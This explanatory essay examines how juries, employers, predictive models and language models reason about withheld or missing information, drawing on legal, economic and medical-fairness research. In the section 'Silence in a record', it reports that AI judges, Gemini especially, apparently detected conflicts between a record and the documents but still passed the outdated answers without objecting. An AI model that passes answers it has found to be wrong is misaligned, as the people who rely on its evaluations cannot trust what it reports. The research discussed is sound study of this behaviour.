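Researchers have put language models in the role of jurors, but not to test whether they can ignore what they have been shown. *Large language models (LLMs) as jurors* (2025) repeated an earlier mock jury experiment with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 to see how they reacted to things like the defendant's race and social status. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) tested how simulated jurors respond to emotional appeals by defendants. Harrington and Stillwell's *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror* comes closest to testing exclusion. It used mock trials with redacted confessions and found that GPT-4, Claude and Gemini repeatedly failed to interpret the evidence as real jurors do. But a model could differ from jurors by being either better or worse at ignoring a confession.

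There appears to be no published experiment in which researchers showed a model a piece of evidence, told it that a judge had ruled the evidence inadmissible, and compared its verdict with that of a copy that never saw the evidence. This would be easy to run because Kassin and Sommers's wiretap trial already has the right conditions, although researchers would need to write a new case, since models may have read about the original in pretraining. They should also give both copies the same general instruction about inadmissible evidence, so that any difference in verdicts isn't caused by a difference in instructions.

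The existing experiments also don't cover the strongest models available at the end of 2026. Christian and Mazor's results come from GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model, and Shah and colleagues tested the newest models in any of these studies. The strongest models may do better, as GPT-5.2 did with the order of evidence, but newer models haven't always been more resistant. Claude-4.5-Sonnet was among the most recent of the eight judges that Kapetanovic and colleagues tested, and its scores shifted the most.

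## What does a decision-maker infer from missing information?

A factfinder who knows or suspects that something is missing can treat the gap as evidence. If a prosecutor calls no eyewitness to a robbery on a busy street, jurors may conclude that nobody saw the defendant there, or they may suspect that a witness did see him and the judge kept the testimony out. Withholding information therefore doesn't always leave people with the judgment they would have reached if they had never thought about it, and what they infer depends on why they think it is missing.

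### Proof that never appears

Suppose the probability of guilt starts at 50% and the police search the defendant's home. These searches find proof, such as stolen goods, for 80% of guilty defendants and no innocent ones. If courts always admit what the police find, a jury that sees no proof should think guilt much less likely. Of 200 defendants, 100 of them guilty, juries will see no proof against 20 guilty people and 100 innocent ones, so the probability of guilt falls to 20/120, or about 17%.

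Now suppose courts exclude half of the proof the police find, because the searches were unlawful. The jury knows this but doesn't know in which cases. Another 40 guilty defendants come to trial with no proof against them, so the probability of guilt when the jury sees none is 60/160, or 37.5%.

An innocent defendant faces the same evidence under both rules, but the jury thinks he is more than twice as likely to be guilty under the second rule as under the first. The jury is reasoning correctly, because 37.5% of the defendants who look the same to it are guilty.

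In general, let p be the starting probability of guilt, s the share of guilty cases in which a search finds proof, and x the share of that proof that courts exclude. When no proof appears, the probability of guilt is

p(1 − s + sx) / [p(1 − s + sx) + 1 − p].

If x is 1, no jury ever sees such proof, so a jury learns nothing about guilt from its absence. The formula then gives p, and the probability of guilt stays at 50%.

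The rest of the evidence can turn this difference into a wrongful conviction. Suppose an innocent man happens to resemble the robber, and the resemblance has a likelihood ratio of 2. If courts admit all proof, the resemblance raises the probability of his guilt from 17% to 29%. If they exclude half of it, the probability rises from 37.5% to 55%. To reach 90%, the prosecution's remaining evidence, including the resemblance, would need a combined ratio of 45 under the first rule but only 15 under the second.

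McAdams, Dharmapala and Garoupa (2014) analyse this effect with an economic model in *Do Exclusionary Rules Convict the Innocent?* They conclude that how exclusion affects convictions depends on how rational jurors are and on what motivates the prosecutor. The prosecutor's motives plausibly matter, since one who pursues only people she believes guilty may continue with a weak case because she has seen the excluded proof, and a shrewd juror could take the weak case as a hint that such proof exists. A prosecutor who cares only about winning might drop the case once she lost the proof.

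Jurors may also misjudge how often courts exclude proof. If they assume that courts never do, they will put guilt at 17% instead of 37.5%, and guilty defendants will benefit. If they assume that courts exclude half of all proof when the real share is 1 in 100, they will put guilt at 37.5% instead of about 17%. The criminal defence lawyer who writes the blog Simple Justice (2011) considered this second mistake the realistic danger, because he thought jurors would naturally assume that every trial involves excluded evidence, although courts very rarely suppress any. He suggested telling jurors that nobody was hiding terrible evidence from them, even though this would occasionally be false. He also objected that excluding a coerced statement or a suggestive identification makes verdicts more accurate, so exclusion doesn't only trade accuracy for other aims.

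### Silence from someone with a stake

People usually have more reason to be suspicious when the person who controls the information would gain from hiding it. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts explain why in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986).

In a simple example, job applicants have exam scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and each can show the employer their certificate or withhold it. If the employer assumed that applicants who withheld their scores were average, everyone with a score above 50 would show it. The remaining applicants would then average 25, so everyone above 25 would show theirs too. This continues until only the applicants with the very lowest scores have nothing to gain by disclosing them. An employer who understands this will assume that anyone who withholds a score has a very low one, and will learn nearly every score without requiring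 disclosure.

This reasoning holds only if the employer knows that the applicant has a score, showing it is free, and nobody can forge a certificate. Suppose half of the applicants never sat the exam and can't prove that they didn't. Applicants with low scores can now hide among them. The process stops when everyone with a score above about 41 shows it, and the silent group, which includes both low scorers and people with no score, also averages about 41. Applicants who never took the exam would have averaged 50, so, like the innocent defendant after the search, they are underrated because the employer can't tell them apart from the people who are hiding something.

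Milgrom and Roberts also showed that a decision-maker can need less sophistication when interested parties have opposed aims, because each side has a reason to reveal what the other would rather hide. A trial has this structure, but a job application or a user's account of a quarrel usually doesn't.

Courts sometimes forbid inferences from missing information. An American prosecutor may not suggest to jurors that a defendant's refusal to testify is a sign of guilt, because the right to silence would protect defendants little if silence could be used against them. A predictive model can learn this kind of inference from its data. If past borrowers who left a question blank defaulted more often, and the model can detect the blank, it will estimate a higher risk for new applicants who leave it blank.

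### When selective evidence misleads

When a party chooses what evidence to show, a decision-maker can learn from the choice as well as from the evidence. Bull and Watson (2018), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation*, separate the two. Their example is a man accused of robbing a shop at 10:00 p.m. who has a surveillance video of himself at a stadium 20 miles away at 9:20. The face-value signal is what jurors can infer from the video's existence alone. He could have driven to the shop in time, but such a video is more likely to exist if he is innocent. The litigant-type signal is what jurors can infer about his private knowledge from his decision to show the video. They might think that only an innocent man would bother with such a weak alibi, or that only a guilty one would have arranged it.

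If the video's face-value signal is strong compared with anything the decision to show it could reveal, the video helps the defendant whatever jurors think of his motives. So every defendant who has such a video shows it, and because the jury expects this, the video is worth exactly its face value as evidence. If the signal is weak, the video's effect depends on what the jury believes about which defendants show videos. Defendants have to guess those beliefs, and they can guess wrong even if they all reason well.

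A hypothetical example shows how bad the result can be. Suppose there are 100 innocent and 100 guilty defendants who know whether they committed the crime, and a video exists for 60 of the innocent and 40 of the guilty. The jury convicts whenever guilt is more likely than not.

- If everyone with a video shows it, the jury acquits those 100 people and convicts the rest, and is right 60% of the time.
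- If the court excludes all the videos, the jury can only guess, and is right 50% of the time.
- Suppose innocent defendants fear that a video will look like a contrived alibi and keep it back, while guilty ones expect it to work and show it. The jury believes the opposite, that only innocent people show videos. It acquits the 40 guilty defendants who show one and convicts everybody else, including all 100 innocent people. It is right 30% of the time.

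The misunderstanding makes the result 20 percentage points worse than exclusion would, while the best use of the video makes it only 10 points better. Bull and Watson prove more generally that when the litigant's private information is strong enough, the possible loss from misleading evidence exceeds the possible gain from its face value. They therefore recommend excluding an item if the litigant-type signal could outweigh its face value, and they interpret "probative value" in Rule 403 as the face-value signal. In an extension with two documents, they show that a court should sometimes admit both or neither, which resembles the rule that lets an opponent complete a partial statement.

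The case for exclusion here depends on judging a policy by its worst outcome. Bull and Watson defend this standard by arguing that defendants and jurors have little chance to learn each other's expectations. A court that thought such complete misunderstandings were rare would admit more evidence. It could also remove the problem by compelling disclosure, since jurors can infer nothing about someone's motives from a video that everyone must hand over. An AI's operator can often do this more easily than a court, by requiring the same documents from every applicant.

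### What jurors assume about insurance

Courts keep juries in civil cases from hearing whether the parties are insured, partly so that people aren't put at a disadvantage in court for having bought insurance. They seldom tell jurors that anything is missing. In *Jury Room Ruminations on Forbidden Topics*, Diamond and Vidmar (2001) called this "blindfolding" and doubted that it always works, because it assumes that jurors won't consider a subject unless someone mentions it at trial.

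The researchers could check this because the Arizona courts had let them film real juries. The American Bar Foundation's *Researching Law* (2007) reports that the jurors knew about the cameras and 95% agreed to take part. The 2001 article used preliminary data from 40 juries, and *Kettleful of Law* (Diamond, Murphy and Rose, 2012) analysed all 50.

In 31 of the 50 cases, jurors discussed the parties' insurance and showed no sign of knowing that it was legally irrelevant. In 34, they discussed lawyers' fees, which they are also told nothing about and which the winner usually has to pay out of the award. Jurors in eight cases worried about tax.

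Jurors filled gaps in what they were told about insurance by drawing on experience and clues from the trial. One juror was sure that the money would not come out of the defendant's pocket, because otherwise there would have been no trial. Members of another jury reasoned that an injured young man might have been covered by his parents' policy, since he was living at home. In a third case, the judge had told the jury to disregard insurance, but a juror still inferred from the evidence about a woman's doctor that she must belong to a health plan. Many jurors did not want to pay a plaintiff for bills that an insurer had already paid.

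Diamond and Salerno, in *Empirical analysis of juries in tort cases*, explain why these subjects come up so readily. The judge tells jurors to compensate the plaintiff fully. To them, a plaintiff who has to give a third of the award to a lawyer won't be fully compensated, and one whose insurer has already paid may need less. Jurors sometimes asked about insurance or costs during the trial, and the judge did not answer 15 of 25 such questions.

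These discussions seem to have changed few awards. One jury added a third to its award for lawyers' fees after misreading an instruction, one added about 1% for the days the plaintiffs had spent in court, and one deducted tax from lost wages. Diamond and colleagues found no award that a jury had openly adjusted for insurance. But they could observe only what jurors said, and jurors who knew they were being filmed may have kept some reasons to themselves.

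Mock juries behave similarly. In a 2011 experiment by Greene, Hayman and Motyl, 90 juries read about a car crash, and 96% of them discussed at least one forbidden topic, according to a commentary on JD Supra, a website for legal articles.

Jurors paid much less attention to other gaps. Diamond and colleagues also examined 234 occasions in 13 of the trials when the judge upheld an objection, which often leaves a question unanswered. Jurors later discussed the subject of only 14 of these objections, and the researchers could trace the discussion to the forbidden material in only two instances. Both occurred in the same case, where a juror asked why some absent witnesses hadn't come to testify and others replied that what those people had said was hearsay.

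The difference fits Diamond and colleagues' view that a blindfold works only if it is "opaque", meaning jurors are unlikely to make assumptions about what it hides. Nearly every juror knows that drivers carry insurance, but few can guess how a particular witness would have finished a sentence. By this standard, language models should be hard to blindfold, because pretraining gives them general knowledge about almost every subject an operator might leave out of a file.

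### What employers guess

Field experiments show how employers act on such guesses when filling real jobs. Many American cities and states have "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal records on job applications, though employers can usually check later. The laws are meant to help people with convictions get interviews.

In *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after ban-the-box laws barred employers from asking about criminal records on job applications. They randomly varied whether the applicant had a felony conviction and whether his name suggested that he was Black or white. Employers who asked about records were 63% more likely to call back applicants without a conviction than those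 with one.

At companies that had to remove the question about criminal records, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the law and 43% more after it. Black applicants without a record lost callbacks, and white applicants with a record gained them. Employers seem to have replaced accurate information about individuals with a guess based on race. Agan and Starr argue that real differences in conviction rates were too small to justify the change, so employers were probably exaggerating them.

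The experiment measured callbacks, not jobs, and only for young men applying for entry-level work. Evidence about employment is less consistent. *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"* (Doleac and Hansen, 2020) estimated that ban-the-box laws reduced employment among young Black men without a college degree by 3.4 percentage points. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (Burton and Wasser) later corrected errors in the dates and coverage of the laws. The estimate from one national survey hardly changed, but a much larger survey no longer showed a significant effect. *Ban the Box, Convictions, and Public Employment* (Craigie, 2020) found that the laws raised the chance of a public-sector job by about 30% for people with convictions, with no sign of harm to young minority men. This may be because public employers are less inclined to guess who has a conviction, or less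 free to act on their guesses.

*Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Thomas Le Barbanchon, 2015) reports a French experiment in which the public employment service randomly sent participating firms either ordinary résumés or copies without the name, address and other personal details. The researchers expected anonymity to help applicants from immigrant families or poor neighbourhoods, but it widened the gap in interview rates between them and other applicants by roughly 10 percentage points. With ordinary résumés, about 1 in 10 applicants from these backgrounds got an interview, compared with 1 in 8 of the others. With anonymous résumés, the figures were about 1 in 22 and 1 in 6.

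Part of the explanation is that firms could refuse to take part, and those that agreed had already been treating minority applicants comparatively well. Anonymity stopped them from doing so. The researchers also suggest that recruiters had used names and addresses to make allowances. They gave less weight to a spell of unemployment when the applicant had probably faced discrimination, but couldn't do this without the name. The withheld name would have helped explain the unemployment, much as the police photograph would have explained the witness's identification.

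The results provide little evidence about firms that discriminate, because such firms had good reason to decline to take part. *Do Anonymous Job Application Procedures Level the Playing Field?* (2012), by Olof Åslund and Oskar Nordström Skans, found that women and applicants from ethnic minorities became more likely to get an interview when part of the city administration in Gothenburg, Sweden, adopted anonymous applications. Women also received more job offers, but minority applicants did not. The study compared districts that were not randomly assigned, so it is weaker evidence than the French experiment.

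Together, these studies suggest asking what the decision-maker will use in place of the hidden information. An employer who can't see an applicant's record can still guess at it from the applicant's name, and a predictive model can use proxies for a variable it isn't given. If a fact is removed from a language model's training data, the model may still infer it from the remaining documents.

### Silence in a record

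In Shah and colleagues' test, AI judges inferred too much from missing information. They caught far fewer outdated internet standards when an incomplete record listed those standards as "in force" than when they had no record.

That statement was false, so the judges might simply have believed it. The researchers therefore also tried a true line that said only "no replacement recorded". The judges treated this lack of an entry much as they had treated the statement that the standard was still current. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 6 of the 24 outdated standards instead of 1, GPT-5.5 caught 10 instead of 9, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 instead of 9, and Gemma 4 26B again caught none. All four still caught fewer than they had with no record at all.

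The missing entry was only weak evidence that the old standard was still in force. The researchers had deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it had no entry for half of the replaced standards and for all of the others. A missing entry was therefore twice as likely if the old standard was still in force than if it had been replaced. A judge who was 95% sure from the documents that it had been replaced should have remained 90% sure after finding no entry. If the record had omitted only 1 replacement in 100, the missing entry should have reduced that confidence to 16%, and the judge would have been right to pass the answer.

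So the judges behaved as if the record were nearly complete. They had no instructions to the contrary in the prompt, and trusting a record is often sensible. When the record was complete, each of the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated standards. With the correct entries, three judges also no longer objected wrongly to any standard that a newer document had merely updated, and Claude made four such errors instead of nine.

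Less reassuringly, the judges almost never mentioned the conflict between the record and the documents. With the "in force" line, Gemini missed 23 of the 24 outdated standards and raised no objection to those answers. When the researchers gave the judges a way to report such conflicts, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24, Gemma for three, GPT-5.5 for two and Claude for none. Gemini had apparently detected many of the conflicts and passed the answers anyway. It isn't clear whether the other three detected them.

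Shah and colleagues can't say why the judges followed the record. The judges may have trusted it, given too much weight to a short, explicit line next to the question, or treated the line as part of the task rather than as evidence. The test was also small, covering only 36 standards across two random sets of deleted entries, though both sets gave similar results.

### Should a model be told that something is missing?

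In the search example, the answer depends on what exactly the jury hears.

| What the jury knows | Probability of guilt when no proof appears |
|---|---|
| Nothing about exclusion, so it assumes that courts admit all proof | 17% |
| Courts exclude half of the proof that searches find | 37.5% |
| The court excluded nothing in this case | 17% |
| The court excluded proof in this case | 100% |

A notice that evidence was withheld in a particular case can reveal what the court meant to hide. If searches never find proof against innocent people, a jury that hears proof was excluded can conclude that the defendant is guilty. Blacking out a line only in files that contain a conviction causes the same problem, because readers soon learn that a black line means a conviction and that a file without one had nothing to remove.

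A notice worded identically in every file avoids this. An operator could tell a model that no file includes a criminal record, whether or not the applicant has one. The model would then have no reason to treat the absence of a record as good news about the applicant. It could still guess from other details whether the applicant has a record, as employers did.

If only some items are missing, the model also needs to know how often they are missing. Shah and colleagues warned the judges only that the record was incomplete and might omit replacements, and most of the judges apparently ignored the record when they should have trusted it less. With a figure, such as "this record omits about half of all replacements", a judge could work out how much weight to give the absence of a recorded replacement. The researchers didn't try giving a figure, so it isn't known whether the judges would have used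 it correctly.

The experience with juries suggests explicitly addressing subjects that a model will think of anyway. Diamond and colleagues argue that an explicit instruction about lawyers' fees, tax and time in court would have corrected the jurors' misunderstandings in the three cases where those misunderstandings changed the award, though some jurors might have ignored it. A notice about a detail that the model would never have considered is more likely to prompt guessing than prevent it. To find out which kind of detail is missing, an operator can run the same files with and without the notice and check both sets of answers against known outcomes.

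## Does hiding race or sex from a predictive model make its decisions fairer?

Removing race or sex from a predictive model's inputs, unlike telling a language model to ignore it, ensures that the model doesn't use it directly. But the remaining variables usually act as partial proxies for it, and the model may then make more mistakes about one group than another. Whether its decisions become fairer depends on which mistakes do the most harm and what other information the model has.

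### What happens when a variable is dropped?

Suppose a college wants to predict which applicants will graduate. It has records of 800 past students, with 100 from group A and 100 from group B at each of four test scores. At every score, students from group B were more likely to graduate, perhaps because fewer of them had paid for test coaching.

| Test score | Group A: share who graduated | Group B: share who graduated | Both groups together |
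|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35% | 55% | 45% |
| 60 | 45% | 65% | 55% |
| 70 | 55% | 75% | 65% |
| 80 | 65% | 85% | 75% |

A model fitted to these records adds 1 percentage point to an applicant's predicted chance of graduating for each extra point of score, and 20 for belonging to group B. If the college admits everyone whose predicted chance is at least 60%, applicants from group A need a score of 80 and those from group B need 60.

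If the college deletes the group from its records, the model can learn only the averages in the last column, and everyone needs a 70 to be admitted. This cutoff is wrong for both groups, because the college admits students from group A who score 70 and have a 55% chance of graduating, and rejects students from group B who score 60 and have a 65% chance.

Suppose the records also show where each student lived. At every score, 80% of students from the north of the city belong to group B, and 80% from the south belong to group A. Living in the north doesn't help anyone graduate, but a model that isn't given the group will predict a chance of graduating 12 percentage points higher for northerners. Neighbourhood has become a proxy, meaning permitted information that partly reveals what was withheld. At a score of 60, the model predicts a 61% chance for northerners and 49% for southerners, so it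 admits northerners from group A, whose real chance is 45%, and rejects southerners from group B, whose real chance is 65%.

If 800 new applicants resemble the past students, each model admits 400 of them:

| What the model knows | Admitted from group B | Admitted students who graduate |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 200 | 280 |
| Score and neighbourhood | 260 | 282 |
| Score and group | 300 | 290 |

The proxy restores more than half of the places that group B lost but only 2 of the 10 lost graduates, because some of those places go to the wrong people.

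Dropping a variable from a real model can also affect groups unequally. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) reports that removing sex from one model increased its prediction error by 5.8% for women and 1.5% for men but reduced it by 5.3% for Native Americans.

Deleting race from a patient's record doesn't always hide it from a model, because it may be impossible to remove from other data, such as medical images. Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*, point out that AI models can often identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray, although people can see no sign of it there.

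### Which kind of fairness?

Adibi and Sadatsafavi discuss three common definitions of a fair score:

- **Independence:** the score reveals nothing about a person's group.
- **Separation:** among people with the same outcome, the score doesn't depend on the group, so a model makes each kind of mistake equally often in every group.
- **Sufficiency:** a given score means the same chance of the outcome in every group.

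The impossibility theorem shows that, except in special cases, no score can satisfy all three. In the college example, the model that uses group membership satisfies sufficiency, since 65% of applicants with a predicted 65% chance of graduating would graduate, whichever group they belong to. But it rejects 67.5% of the applicants from group A who would have graduated and only 20% of those from group B. The model that uses only the score rejects 40% of those applicants from group A and 43% from group B. Someone who defines fairness as equal error rates would prefer this model, even though fewer of its admitted students graduate.

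Models that read chest X-rays show a similar conflict. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold* (2026) tested 117 of them on images from two hospitals. At one hospital, no model was significantly better for one race than another at ranking patients by how likely they were to have a given condition. Yet when the researchers applied the same cutoff to everyone, 107 of the models had significantly different false alarm rates by race. The typical gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays of patients without the condition.

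### Reasons to hide the attribute

Some of the best reasons for hiding race or sex have little to do with accuracy. If a firm's records show that women tend to leave sooner than men, an American employer still can't lawfully prefer men for that reason, however accurate the prediction. Hiding sex from a hiring model to comply with that law is an extrinsic exclusion, and an inspector can easily check it by reading the list of variables. Some legal risk remains, because a hiring rule that never mentions sex may still be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes women and the employer can't justify it.

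Hiding the attribute may also help when past outcomes reflect mistreatment. If managers made a workplace hostile to women and the women's performance suffered, a model trained on the firm's records will predict that women perform worse. The prediction may be accurate for that workplace, but it is a bad reason to reject women. Without the sex variable, the model can't learn this pattern directly, though it may still learn some of it from proxies.

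Surveys mostly suggest that people would trust a medical formula that uses their race, although fear of distrust is another argument for leaving race out. Adibi and Sadatsafavi report a survey of 994 adults in 43 countries, in which 75% were comfortable with race or ethnicity as a predictor in medical calculators, but only 47% with postcode, a common substitute. When the doctor explained the reason for using race, 88% were comfortable with it. In a survey of 1,750 American adults, about 80% wanted their doctor to use all available information, including race. People may feel differently about a lender or an employer, who doesn't share their interest in an accurate answer.

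Critics of medical formulas also object that race is a social category, not a biological one. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) replies that this has no bearing on whether race helps predict illness. Different living conditions can make a social category informative. But the paper notes that there has been little research into how removing race affects the health disparities critics want to reduce.

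### Changing the cutoff instead of the prediction

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that fairness should affect how people use a prediction, not how they make it. A college that wants to admit more students from a disadvantaged group should still predict each applicant's success as accurately as possible, using race if it helps. It can then set different cutoffs for different groups. In their analysis of college admissions, including race in the prediction could increase both equity and efficiency.

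The college example shows how both can improve together. Giving the model each applicant's group raises the number of students admitted from group B from 200 to 300 and the total number of graduates from 280 to 290. But group B gains only because its scores understate its prospects. If the two groups' graduation rates were swapped, a model given this information would admit only 100 students from group B. The college could still use a cutoff of 70 for both groups, which would admit the same students as the blind model. As in Good's theorem, information can't make the best available decision worse if the decision-maker is free to ignore it.

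In 2023 the Supreme Court banned race-based affirmative action in American college admissions. *The Impact of Race-Blind and Test-Optional Admissions on Racial Diversity and Merit* (Sirolly, Ma and Kanoria, 2025) used applications from 2012 to 2020 to estimate the effect of ending racial preferences. At the 34 most selective colleges, which enrol 3% of students, it estimated that the number of underrepresented minority students admitted could fall by a third, while the average score on the SAT admissions test would rise. The effect would be small at the less selective colleges that most students attend. But a higher average score may not mean that more students will succeed if the same score predicts different results in different groups.

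### Predicting the return of cancer

Doctors face a similar choice when deciding how closely to monitor patients after bowel cancer surgery. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, studied 4,230 patients in a California health system. The cancer returned within three years in 9.5% of white patients and 12.5% to 13.8% of patients in the other groups.

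The researchers compared a model that left out race and ethnicity with one that included them, treating a predicted risk of 5% or more as high. In the table, a missed recurrence is a patient rated low-risk whose cancer returned, and a false alarm is a patient rated high-risk whose cancer didn't return.

| Patients | Missed recurrences, without race | Missed recurrences, with race | False alarms, without race | False alarms, with race |
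|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 7.9% | 69.1% | 64.1% |
| Black | 8.3% | 7.0% | 65.0% | 74.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% | 9.2% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% | 1.6% | 64.4% | 81.9% |

The model without race data missed recurrences almost four times as often in Hispanic patients as in white patients. Including race reduced missed recurrences in every minority group but increased them in white patients. It also widened the largest gap in false alarm rates between groups from 5.6 to 17.8 percentage points. Both models missed about 7% of recurrences overall, so including race mainly changed whose recurrences the model missed.

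Khor and colleagues conclude that leaving out race could lead to worse care for minorities. They set the cutoff low because missing a recurrence does far more harm than an unnecessary test. But the evidence isn't strong, because the improvement from including race amounts to only three or four Hispanic patients and about one Black patient. They also calculated net benefit, which weighs the recurrences a model catches against its false alarms. By that measure, including race was better for Hispanic and Asian patients but slightly worse for Black and white patients.

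Race can also help a model interpret another variable. Patients with a family history of bowel cancer are at higher risk, but a blank family history is less reassuring if the patient's relatives had little access to doctors who could have diagnosed it. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality* tested a screening model that could give family history a different weight for Black patients. A model without race as an input has to use the same weight for everyone, even if the records are less complete for one group.

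### Estimating kidney function

Removing race from estimates of kidney function has had much more support. Doctors usually estimate how well the kidneys filter blood by using the patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product. In earlier studies, Black participants had higher average creatinine than others with the same measured kidney function. The standard equation from 2009 therefore multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients, which made their kidneys appear healthier.

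The race multiplier could delay a Black patient's transplant. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains that American patients can start to build up waiting time once their kidney function falls to about 20 on the standard scale. The multiplier raised an estimate of 18 to 20.9, so a Black patient with that estimate had to get sicker before starting to build up waiting time.

In 2021, a task force recommended removing race from the equation used to estimate kidney function, and the national transplant network required the new equation from July 2022. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation and Access to Kidney Transplantation for Black Patients* describes the change as letting doctors refer Black patients for a transplant at the same point in the disease as everyone else. The requirement applied to new registrations but not to Black patients already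 on the waiting list.

The new equation wasn't more accurate overall. Researchers compared three versions with direct measurements of kidney function in 4,050 people:

| Equation | Typical error for Black patients | Typical error for others |
|---|---|---|
| With race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| Old equation without the multiplier | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| New equation, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

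Deleting the multiplier without refitting the equation would have put the whole error on Black patients. Refitting spread the error across both groups, as the college's blind model did. For Black patients, the typical error is about as large as before but in the opposite direction. They used to tend to qualify for a transplant later than their measured kidney function would justify, and now they tend to qualify sooner.

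Laboratories can reduce the error by also measuring cystatin C, another substance in the blood. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a review of earlier studies, reports that race made no difference to the accuracy of equations based on cystatin C.

McGovern (2026) reports in *From Equation to Equity* that health systems have adopted the new equation unevenly. In June, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organizations called for using it in medication decisions too. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of medical specialties and institutions moving away from formulas that use race.

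### Why the answers differ

Removing race seems right for kidney estimates and doubtful for bowel cancer predictions, mainly because of who bears the more harmful mistakes. Accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference. The old kidney equation, which included race, delayed care for Black patients, while the cancer model without race would have withheld monitoring from minority patients who needed it. But the same mistake can have several consequences, since an estimate of kidney function that is too low may bring a transplant forward and also lead a doctor to prescribe too little of a drug.

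Whether a model needs race also depends on whether doctors can measure what race stands in for. Cystatin C makes race unnecessary in the kidney equation. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) examined the same question for lung function, using health data from Britain and the United States. In the British data, adding race to a model that included height reduced its average error for Black people by 47%. Once the model also included sitting height, waist size and immigration status, adding race still reduced the error, but by only 25%. In the American data, the reduction fell from 30% to 11%.

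The same lung formula can help people in one setting and harm them in another. Doctors compare a patient's breathing test with the result expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Older formulas predicted lower results for Black patients, which could hide disease. The formula that professional societies now recommend gives the same prediction regardless of race, so Black patients are more likely to get a diagnosis, but also more likely to fail the breathing test for a job such as firefighting. In 1978, American regulators required a racial adjustment for cotton workers to protect Black applicants from losing out on jobs.

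A formula that omits race can still contain assumptions about it. Adibi and Sadatsafavi calculate that the new lung formula behaves as if pollution, poverty and other harmful conditions caused 62% of the gap in lung function between Black and white Americans. An earlier study estimated their share at 26%. If that estimate is right, the new formula will label some healthy Black people as ill, but if the true share is higher than 62%, it will still miss disease in some Black people.

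By May 2026, medical societies had removed race from formulas for lung function, kidney function, heart disease risk and the chance of a vaginal birth after a caesarean. Two other societies kept it in their formulas for chest surgery and bone fractures because they judged that removing it would reduce accuracy too much for underserved patients.

### The pneumonia model that got asthma backwards

It can be safer to keep a misleading variable where people can see it. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that predicted pneumonia patients' risk of death to help hospitals decide whom to admit. The most accurate models were neural networks, which combine variables in ways that people find hard to follow. But a simpler system that produced readable rules had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

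In the records, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other patients, but only because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. A hospital that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk when deciding whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that had kept them alive.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have tried to fix it, for example by removing asthma from the data, but they couldn't know what other dangerous patterns the networks contained. Pregnant women might also have received more intensive care, and the networks might have learned that pregnancy made pneumonia less dangerous. The researchers instead chose logistic regression, a less accurate method that gives each variable a visible weight. It had also learned the mistaken pattern about asthma, but they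 could correct that weight by hand.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to data on 14,199 of the patients with a method that was both accurate and readable. It adds up a separate risk score for each variable, plus a few for pairs of variables:

log [P(death) / P(survival)] = baseline + score for age + score for asthma + …

Doctors can view each score as a graph and change it without altering the others. The new model was slightly more accurate than logistic regression, and it also gave asthma a negative score. In the graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to reduce the risk, which the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more intensive treatment.

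Deleting asthma and retraining the model would probably have hidden the problem without solving it. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing a variable changes the scores of the variables correlated with it. Many people with asthma would still have been identifiable from wheezing or chronic lung disease, which were also in the data, so those variables could have picked up part of asthma's misleading link to lower risk. Without an asthma score to look at, doctors would have been less likely to notice.

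When a model is trained with asthma as an input, much of the misleading pattern ends up in the score it gives asthma. Doctors can then set that score to zero, or raise it if they know that asthma is dangerous. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes how researchers and a physician used a visual editing tool to set the score to zero. They called this choice conservative because asthma may well increase the risk.

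The original error arose because the records didn't include how intensively hospitals had treated each patient. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests that if developers added this variable and retrained the model, it would probably learn that asthma increases the risk of death. Doctors would then need to ask for each patient's risk under ordinary care, because they have to decide on treatment before the patient receives it.

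A college could use the same editing method to stop neighbourhood from acting as a proxy for group. It would have to collect each student's group, the attribute it wanted to keep out of its decisions, and include it during training so that the model learned to give neighbourhood no weight. It would then use the average of the two groups' predictions for every applicant. This would restore the single cutoff of 70, with all its mistakes about both groups, but applicants would no longer gain an advantage from living in the north.

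## What does a model lack after a topic is filtered from its training data?

A developer can hide race or asthma from a predictive model by deleting one column of a table. Removing medicine or hacking from a language model's training data is harder, because the relevant facts are scattered across millions of web pages, papers and books. The developer has to decide what counts as part of the topic and then find it. The filter will miss some of that text and remove some harmless text.

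Filtering a topic from the training data affects every later user of the model, doctors as well as criminals, while excluding evidence from one trial or cutting information from one prompt affects only that case. To make an exception for doctors, someone has to train the model further or supply the missing facts in the prompt.

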